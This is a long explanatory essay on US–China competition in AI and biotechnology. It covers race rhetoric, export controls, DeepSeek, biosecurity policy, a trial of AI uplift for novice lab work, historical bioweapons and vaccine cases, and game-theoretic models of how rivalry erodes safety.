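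People who profit from talk of a race can still be right that there is one. The Transformer article concedes that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns, and the Chinese government, not a lobbyist, set the goal for 2030. The industry also has no single reason to exaggerate, since Nvidia gains from selling to China and Anthropic gains from stopping those sales. The critics have connections too. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research bodies that the article credits with shaping Biden's export controls.

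The lobbying record does justify giving little weight to the companies' testimony about China. People have used the China argument to support both stopping chip exports and allowing them, which suggests it does more to win support for a policy than to explain what China is doing. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the competition is real but that the idea of one decisive race to AGI needs closer examination. This middle position fits the evidence fairly well.

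### How belief in a race can produce one

A mistaken belief in a race can still matter, because it can come true. The situation resembles what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is each side's best outcome, but only if each expects the other to hold back. Suppose a government scores the outcomes as follows: 4 if both countries hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Let *q* be the chance, in its own estimate, that the rival will race. Then its expected scores are:

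Hold back: 4(1 − *q*)

Race: 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q*

Racing scores better than restraint once *q*, the probability that the other government will race, is above one third. Two governments that would both prefer mutual restraint will therefore race if each sees a 40 per cent chance that the other will. The numbers are only illustrative, but the threshold falls as the consequences of being left behind get worse. If being left behind scored −7 instead of 0, the threshold would be 10 per cent. Talk of an enemy nearing a decisive advantage therefore encourages racing both by raising each government's estimate of *q* and by lowering the threshold.

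Events around the Chinese company DeepSeek show how such suspicion can grow. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and it tightened the rules in each of the next two years. In its last days it added a framework to control worldwide access to AI computing power, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes. Officials in Washington saw the controls as a way to protect a lead. Chinese developers faced higher costs and uncertain supplies, which gave them a strong reason to get more out of the chips they could buy.

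DeepSeek combined Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American rules, with models and software that needed less computing, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. A week later American technology shares tumbled, and Nvidia's loss of market value set a record, according to a Reuters report that the policy analyst Adam Thierer cited to Congress. Trump called the release a "wakeup call" for American companies, and Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", according to Steidler's *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*. In February Palantir's chief technology officer told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) opens with this remark.

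The American reaction to DeepSeek's R1 rested on little new evidence about what the Chinese state wanted. R1 showed that a Chinese firm could build a good model cheaply, and many Americans treated that ability as proof of intent. Yet DeepSeek had released the model openly, which would be odd if China were secretly racing to be first. OpenAI claimed, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, R1 is even weaker evidence of a Chinese bid to be first, because distillation can only help a developer catch up with models that already exist.

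Washington's response to DeepSeek's R1 model was mixed. According to the Internet Governance Project (2025), Trump also called R1 a "very good development" because it would make AI cheaper, and he answered "no" when a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat. Lawfare published an argument that if the United States and China really were evenly matched, they should race less.

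The cycle is easier to see in chip policy than in speeches. Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and China's escalating response each lead to harsher measures from the other side. According to Phenomenal World, Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. By the time Trump began to loosen the restrictions, Beijing had its own reasons to keep American chips out, since the United States had cut off China's supply once and could do so again.

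## The contest in biotechnology

China depends on American technology for advanced chips, but in medicine American companies often depend on Chinese ones. American drug companies hire Chinese contractors for research and manufacturing, and increasingly buy the rights to drugs that Chinese firms invented. WuXi AppTec, one of the largest contractors, earned about 65 per cent of its 2023 revenue from American customers, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). When an American trade association surveyed 124 biopharmaceutical companies in 2024, 79 per cent had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer.

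Biotechnology means engineering living things, or parts of them, to make something useful. States want drugs, factories where microbes make fuels, chemicals and materials that they would otherwise import, and crops that survive drought or need less fertiliser. Armed forces want vaccines, better treatment for the wounded and early warning of a biological attack. Biological data, such as genome sequences and health records, has also become valuable, because developers use it to train AI models. In September 2026, American legislators from both parties introduced a bill to treat genetic data systems as critical infrastructure, as National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* reports.

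Most of this competition, like the wider economic contest, has no point at which one country finally wins, and a cancer drug discovered in China works equally well for patients in the United States. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a more serious worry, because a country that makes another's medicines could withhold them in a crisis.

### China's rise and the American response

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to study the field and recommend policy. Its main report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), includes a part titled "The United States Must Win the Biotechnology Race". The commission wanted the government to spend $15 billion over five years, partly to attract private capital, according to Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage*. CSIS's *Understanding the National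 Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* quotes its warning that the country had three years to act or risk "a setback from which we may never recover". The commission's members included four members of Congress, academics, former defence and intelligence officials, and leaders from the industry it wanted to subsidise.

By 2024 China was starting more clinical trials each year than any other country (NSCEB, 2026). Reforms in the 2010s let Chinese scientists test drugs in people sooner, and many American companies now go to China for their first human trials. In 2025 foreign companies agreed to about $136 billion of licensing deals for Chinese drugs. Such totals usually include payments due only if a drug succeeds, so Chinese firms will probably receive much less. China's 2026 five-year plan again lists biomedicine and biomanufacturing among its priorities.

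The United States has caused some of its own decline. The commission finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in university research funding and pushed out a quarter of the staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025). Congress has been more receptive to the commission's advice. By early 2026, it had passed 21 of the provisions the commission backed, and the White House had acted on nine recommendations, by NSCEB's own count.

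The best-known of the new laws is the BIOSECURE Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. It will stop federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and from contracting with firms that use them for federal work, according to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026). An earlier bill named WuXi AppTec, the genetics company BGI and three others. The final Act names no companies and lets officials choose them, according to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026). The White House budget office must publish the first list of these companies by 18 December 2026. If agencies use all the time the law allows, the prohibitions will start in mid to late 2028, after the commission's three-year deadline has passed, and existing contracts can continue until about 2033.

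Congress gave companies a long time to change suppliers because they cannot do it quickly. In the trade association's survey, 52 per cent of companies said that moving the manufacture of a drug already on sale could take two to eight years. Companies that want to keep their suppliers have a reason to give long estimates, but a new factory does need test runs and regulatory approval.

A court case over WuXi AppTec shows how weak the evidence behind a national security label can be. In June 2026 the defence department added the company to its list of Chinese military companies. The department cited a 5.32 per cent stake held by a state-linked fund, but that figure was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi. The fund owned closer to 0.001 per cent of the company, according to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*. A federal court suspended the listing in a preliminary ruling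 in August, and the department removed the company in November. By then customers had cancelled contracts. The budget office can still put WuXi on its own list. China Daily, a state newspaper, also attacked the American restrictions in *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026).

In October the Treasury went further and proposed banning many American investments in Chinese biotechnology, but drug companies could still license Chinese medicines, as Angus Liu reports in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the proposal and said that America should not boost China's industry while its own laboratories "go empty", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026). The exemption for licensing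 suggests that the government is not ready to give up Chinese drugs. A pending bill would extend the screening to licensing deals.

### What AI adds

The main AI tools in biotechnology are models trained on biological data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Design models start with a desired shape or function and propose sequences that might produce it. Genome models learn from DNA, much as a language model learns from text, and can estimate the effect of a mutation or write new sequences. Automated laboratories such as XtalPi's then make and test the proposals. The American Genesis Mission plans to combine these kinds of models with automated laboratories in its biology projects.

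AI tools speed up the search for a promising molecule much more than the later stages, because patients still have to take the drug and doctors have to wait for the results. If AI makes promising molecules plentiful, the ability to run trials quickly will matter more, and China is already strong in this area. The competition would then put pressure on drug regulators as well as on AI developers. Some regulatory delay is paperwork, so a faster regulator isn't necessarily careless, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a reform has removed paperwork or necessary checks.

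Understanding how a disease spreads, or why the immune system fails to stop it, can help someone design a vaccine or make the disease worse. Medical and weapons programmes can use similar staff, buildings and equipment, and neither needs a scarce material as obvious as enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have to judge what a laboratory's staff intend, and a rival's large biotechnology industry can look threatening even if all of it is peaceful.

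### Where safety costs time

The United States tightened its safety rules for biology in 2026, during a contest it says it must win. This is evidence against the idea that rivalry always lowers standards, although the details of the rules also show signs of competitive pressure.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published in July, bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. An independent body must first review any project that might fall into that category, and should finish within 90 days where practicable. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous research remains in force until the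 guidance and the review system exist.

Ninety days is short compared with the decade that drug development often takes, but it is long in an epidemic, so the policy lets agencies ask for a faster review in a declared health emergency. They can also ask for one when research is "critical to national security". In a technology race, a government that fears its rival could apply this second exception to a great deal of research. Some infectious disease experts worry instead that the new limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

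Research done entirely on computers is mostly exempt from the ban. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will set up a group to monitor AI in biology but has not prohibited its use in hazardous projects. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since a digital design can't infect anyone and the policy applies once researchers plan to make it. But the exemption also leaves AI-driven biology, the fastest-moving part of the field, with the lightest rules.

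Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialist suppliers, and screening these orders provides a check at the point where a design becomes physical. Suppliers that screen compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and then ship, delay or refuse the order. American screening began as a voluntary practice in the 2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

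On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA only from certified suppliers, who must use government-tested screening software and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027, but does not bind privately funded laboratories or the companies that serve only them. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would do much of this.

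Competition among DNA suppliers is a clear example of a race to the bottom on safety. Screening costs money and slows deliveries, so careful firms lose business to those that skip it, as the new policy's preamble acknowledges. Major American suppliers have asked for a law that covers the whole market, because it would let them screen without losing customers. This competition is commercial and involves no foreign enemy, and domestic regulation could largely fix the problem.

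The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. This would affect their own companies little, since the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers and screening hardly slows AI development, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The article suggests that screening would be a good subject for American and Chinese negotiators because neither government has a strong reason to oppose it. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, which limits what an American law can do alone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about unilateral action, because foreign suppliers that want American customers might adopt American standards.

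Limits on AI models are more expensive for their developers. A company can train its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, add software that blocks them, or reserve the model's strongest biological abilities for vetted scientists. Each measure takes time to test and turns away some legitimate researchers, who may go to a competitor. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run or retrain the model and the developer can't withdraw it. ChinaTalk considers Chinese AI harder to govern because a larger share of it is released this way.

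Some open developers take precautions. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, the genome model it released in 2025. This makes the model less useful for legitimate virology as well as for misuse. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) treats specialised tools of this kind separately from general chatbots. The distinction makes sense because a protein or genome model is most useful to someone who already has a laboratory and training, while a chatbot might help a beginner.

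### How much AI helps a would-be attacker

Terrorists have struggled to make biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and trained scientists, tried in the early 1990s and failed. Much laboratory skill comes from practice, and written instructions convey it poorly. The worry is that AI could tutor beginners and supply some of what they lack. The Decoder reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, though answering these questions doesn't require the practical skill to carry out the procedures.

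The best public test of the difference is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on harmless versions of tasks needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off.

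Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance easily explains. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of those with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. They struggled most with assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements involved.

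With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. AI probably gives beginners using those models a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely.

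A real attacker might do better or worse than the trial's participants. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, find a place to work, avoid the police or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders. It advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which made it harder for anyone to pick a convenient result later.

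Models have improved since then. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The finding of uplift is compatible with the trial, because a state laboratory or well-funded group can check a model's answers and correct its mistakes, whereas a beginner often can't. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and no public laboratory trial has yet tested beginners using the models of 2026. A developer in a hurry to release a model has to decide on weaker evidence than an eight-week trial provides.

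### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

Suspicion has driven a biological arms programme before. President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons but does not provide for inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that hid a huge expansion of weapons research behind work on medicines and vaccines. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

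Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head and later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had just hidden their programme better. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had encouraged this mistake by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme. This is the trust dilemma at its worst, since the Soviet Union armed even though the United States did hold back. The Soviet programme also had causes other than fear. The country had worked on such weapons since the 1920s, and ambitious scientists saw military money as a way to bring modern genetics to a country that had long suppressed it.

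In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, accepted the official explanation in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and a team went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

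According to Alibek's second-hand account, one shift removed a filter and the next failed to replace it. If that is right, Sverdlovsk is weak evidence that haste causes accidents, since the same mistake could have happened in an unhurried programme. It is much better evidence that secrecy makes accidents harder to respond to. Doctors had to treat patients without knowing what had happened, and officials who were hiding the programme could not openly investigate its failures. The Soviet system would have concealed much even without a foreign rival, but here the illegal weapons programme gave it a particular reason to lie.

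### The COVID-19 vaccine race

Russia treated the search for a COVID-19 vaccine as a contest between nations and named its vaccine after the first satellite. It approved Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, when researchers had tested it on only 76 people and had published no results. The phase 3 trial, the large study that shows whether a vaccine works and reveals less common side effects, had not begun. In February 2021 the vaccine's developers reported in *The Lancet* that it was 91.6 per cent effective, although other scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data. In a Levada Center poll that month, 62 per cent of Russians still said they were unwilling to take it.

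The United States was also in a hurry, but it saved time mostly by spending money. The government paid companies to manufacture doses while trials were still running, and accepted that it would have to throw them away if a vaccine failed. Trump wanted a vaccine before the election of 3 November. In October the FDA told companies that it would expect safety data covering a median of at least two months after the final dose. The White House had held up the guidance for weeks, and Trump called the requirement a "political hit job", but the FDA kept it.

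Pfizer announced on 9 November 2020 that its Covid-19 vaccine worked, applied for authorisation on 20 November once it had the safety data, and received it on 11 December. The FDA's rule requiring two months of safety data for half the participants probably delayed the application by between a few days and a few weeks, when more than a thousand Americans were dying of the disease each day. The delay was serious, but it gave the FDA that data before millions of healthy people were offered the vaccine. The FDA could insist on the rule partly because scientists and the vaccine makers publicly supported it. Nine of the companies had pledged in September not to seek approval without phase 3 results, since a vaccine that people distrusted would have been bad for business as well as for public health.

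## Models of how competition reduces safety

Some DNA suppliers skip screening to avoid losing customers, yet the companies racing for a COVID-19 vaccine waited for their safety data. Game theorists have built models of races to work out why competition reduces safety in some cases and not in others. These models help identify when rivalry pushes a developer into risks it would rather avoid, and test whether plausible remedies, such as sharing information or making a technology safer, would work as intended. The models can't measure how careful OpenAI or the Chinese government is.

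### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weak team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, whatever precautions the losing teams took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

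A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety *s*. The laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so winning is worth that much to it. If it loses instead, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which the laggard values at (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking isn't worth the risk if

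*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

Rearranging gives *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. If the leader is safer than that, the laggard cuts its precautions to get in front, and the leader has to cut its own to get back. This continues until the leader's safety has fallen to

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 if *e* = 1, 0.4 if *e* = 0.5, and 1 if *e* = 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 80 per cent, 60 per cent or zero, even though the technology and the teams' skills are the same in all three cases.

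The laggard never wins this race, but its threat to overtake determines how safe the leader can be. The *e* in the formula is the laggard's enmity, and the leader's own enmity does not affect the result. In this model, if the United States leads China, the safety of American AI depends on how much China fears an American victory. An American government that made its victory look less threatening would allow its own developers to take more precautions.

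### How information and extra teams change the danger

In the full model, each team draws its capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than haste. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know every team's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know none.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and turning a rival's win into its own is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *se*ε/µ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or choose complete safety if µ is at least *en*. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up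 to a maximum of 1, so only weaker teams, those with *x* below *en* − *e* + 1, take risks.

These formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
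| Two teams, µ = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Five teams, µ = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Adding more teams usually increases the risk. When capabilities are public, this happens because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. But if each team knows only its own capability, then at µ = 5 the risk falls from 3 to 1 per cent when the number of teams rises from two to five, because weak teams are the ones that take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

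In every row, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. For such a team, cutting precautions definitely increases risk but only slightly improves its odds of winning. A leader that knows its rival is just behind can take almost no precautions without losing its lead, because the rival could win by cutting its own precautions slightly. A leader that knows the gap is wide can take more, but on average the added risk from close races outweighs this benefit. Teams that already know their own capability may still be safer if they also learn their rivals', as in the third row, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate.

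Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Published test scores have since made developers much less ignorant, and no government could take that knowledge away from its laboratories.

Openness is less dangerous in later models. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note that a developer that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to close a gap that doesn't exist, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage settles it. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins.

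Openness also matters more when developers must keep an agreement over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because a firm that can't see what its rival is doing has little reason to trust that the rival has slowed down.

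### A race over many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers complete a series of rounds. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first to finish them all wins a much larger prize. Working safely lowers a developer's payoff in every round. Developers who work unsafely avoid this loss and move *v* times as fast, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out all their gains. A developer that is unsafe throughout faces a setback with probability *p*, and one that is unsafe half the time faces half that risk. Unsafe work may also be discovered in any round, and the developer then loses that round's benefit.

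Developers in this model meet in pairs and tend to adopt the strategy of whoever is doing better, rather than calculating the best one in advance. Some always work safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the cost of precautions or the benefits along the way. Take *v* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.6, and count the average prize money each developer earns per unit of time, with 1 standing for the whole prize won at the safe pace:

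| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer works safely** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer works unsafely** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe developers share the prize and score 0.5 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time but has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping it, so its average score over the time a safe developer needs is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Two unsafe developers split that amount and score 0.3 each. Working unsafely therefore scores higher whatever the rival does, and unsafe work spreads until everyone scores 0.3 instead of the 0.5 they would score if all worked safely.

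The same pattern holds for other values of *v* and *p*. Developers are all better off working safely if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. To see which behaviour spreads, suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. The rows of the table then add up to 1.5*v*(1 − *p*) for unsafe work and 0.5 for safe work, so safety spreads only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). Han and colleagues report these same two thresholds. With *v* = 1.5, they are about 33 and 78 per cent, and a rule that enforces safety helps developers only when the risk of a setback lies between them.

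Developers come to work safely without a rule when the chance that unsafe work causes a setback is above 78 per cent. If that chance is below 33 per cent, a rule does harm by the model's measure. At 20 per cent, for example, two unsafe developers earn 0.6 each, and making them work safely would reduce that to 0.5. In long races the prize is so distant that income from each round matters more, and safe developers usually do well if setbacks or discovery are likely enough. Yet Han and colleagues also find conditions in which developers are too careful, and encouraging more risk would leave everyone in the race better off.

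But "everyone" here means only the developers. Han and colleagues also let setbacks spread to other participants in the race, and the results still hold, but the model leaves out harm to people outside the race. A company may reasonably accept a 20 per cent chance of losing an investment, but the same chance of an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory would be a terrible gamble for the public. The model therefore can't show that regulating such work does harm.

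The thresholds also depend on the harsh assumption that a safe developer gets none of the prize even if its unsafe rival's project collapses. If the safe developer could then finish at its own pace and take the prize, at *p* = 0.6 it would earn 0.6 against an unsafe rival, up from zero, and safety would spread. The upper threshold would fall from 78 to about 54 per cent. A race therefore needs much less regulation if safe developers can still win after an unsafe rival fails.

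Many people compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating is the better choice whatever the other side does. The forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this. The comparison fits the table above, but at *p* = 0.7 an unsafe developer would earn only 0.45 against a safe one, and the race would be a trust dilemma, in which each side does best to be safe if the other is. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) have since tested a version of this race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

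### Racing at a loss

Slowing down can protect a developer from a disaster that would harm only itself, but it offers much less protection from one that would hit everyone, since a rival could still cause it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, they devote a larger share to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

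They also find a critical market size beyond which companies keep racing even though each expects to be worse off when AGI arrives. In a simplified example with invented numbers, AGI has an even chance of causing a disaster that costs every company 30, and otherwise pays the winner 100. With two equal companies, each expects 25 from the prize and −15 from the risk of disaster, a gain of 10. With ten, each expects only 5 from the prize and the same −15, a loss of 10. But a company that dropped out would give up its 5 and still face the disaster, so it would expect to lose 15.

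In the example, all ten companies would gain from an agreement to stop, but none would gain by stopping alone. A company that keeps racing while saying it would like to slow down may therefore be sincere, although a company that only wanted the prize would behave the same way.

In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in one market and increase it in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can also reduce the danger in some circumstances.

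### When a state that is behind gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe apply similar reasoning to states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two rival states decide whether to deploy a new technology before they know how to minimise its risks, which both share. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back from risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and it is close behind, it cuts corners on safety to try to get ahead.

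A rough calculation using the enmity scale from *Racing to the Precipice* shows why hostility matters so much. Suppose a state that is behind can use a risky technology that has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The state values disaster at 0, taking the lead at 1 and remaining behind at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the leader. If *e* is 0.2, the gamble breaks even only when avoiding disaster is certain to bring the lead. If *e* is 0.5, the state needs more than a 25 per cent chance of taking the lead if it avoids disaster. If *e* is 0.8, it needs little more than 6 per cent. A more capable laggard has a better chance, so a state that is both hostile and nearly level with the leader is the most likely to gamble.

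In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a shrinking gap can make the race either safer or more dangerous. A very hostile laggard that catches up no longer needs to gamble, so the shared risk falls. A moderately hostile one may start using the risky technology only once it has caught up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a smaller known gap between two teams never makes the leader safer. If *Safety Not Guaranteed* is the better guide, a government that keeps a very hostile rival slightly behind may be keeping it where it is most tempted to cut corners.

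Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also show that risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more riskily, can reduce the benefit of safety research. Suppose two states have a powerful system that they leave switched off because it has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Engineers then reduce that chance to 10 per cent, and both states decide the system is worth using. The technology is safer, but the risk to the world has gone from zero to at least 10 per cent. In milder cases, the riskier use cancels only part of the improvement.

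The effect arises when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. If they were already using the system at 30 per cent, the same research would make everyone safer. A government can't count on its rival to leave a dangerous system switched off, so risk compensation is a poor reason to abandon safety research. It does give states a good reason to agree on limits before the research succeeds.

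*The IAEA Solution*, a related model, explores one such bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the two sides can avoid a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### Where the assumptions fail

Most of these models' warnings depend on a large advantage from being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, points out that this advantage may be weak or absent. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, and it knows more about customers and future regulation. In *Racing to the Precipice*, such a company would have a low *e*, because it would lose little if a rival won. With *e* = 0.2 and a gap of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety.

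AI development may also be a perpetual race of the kind Askell and colleagues describe, in which companies try to stay ahead but none ever wins outright. Companies in such a race still feel pressure to hurry, especially if the gap is small, but a leader that is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for decades also has a reputation to protect, which would not matter in a race that ends with one winner. The economic contest between the United States and China has no end point either, so the highest risks in these models apply mainly to the contest for superintelligence.

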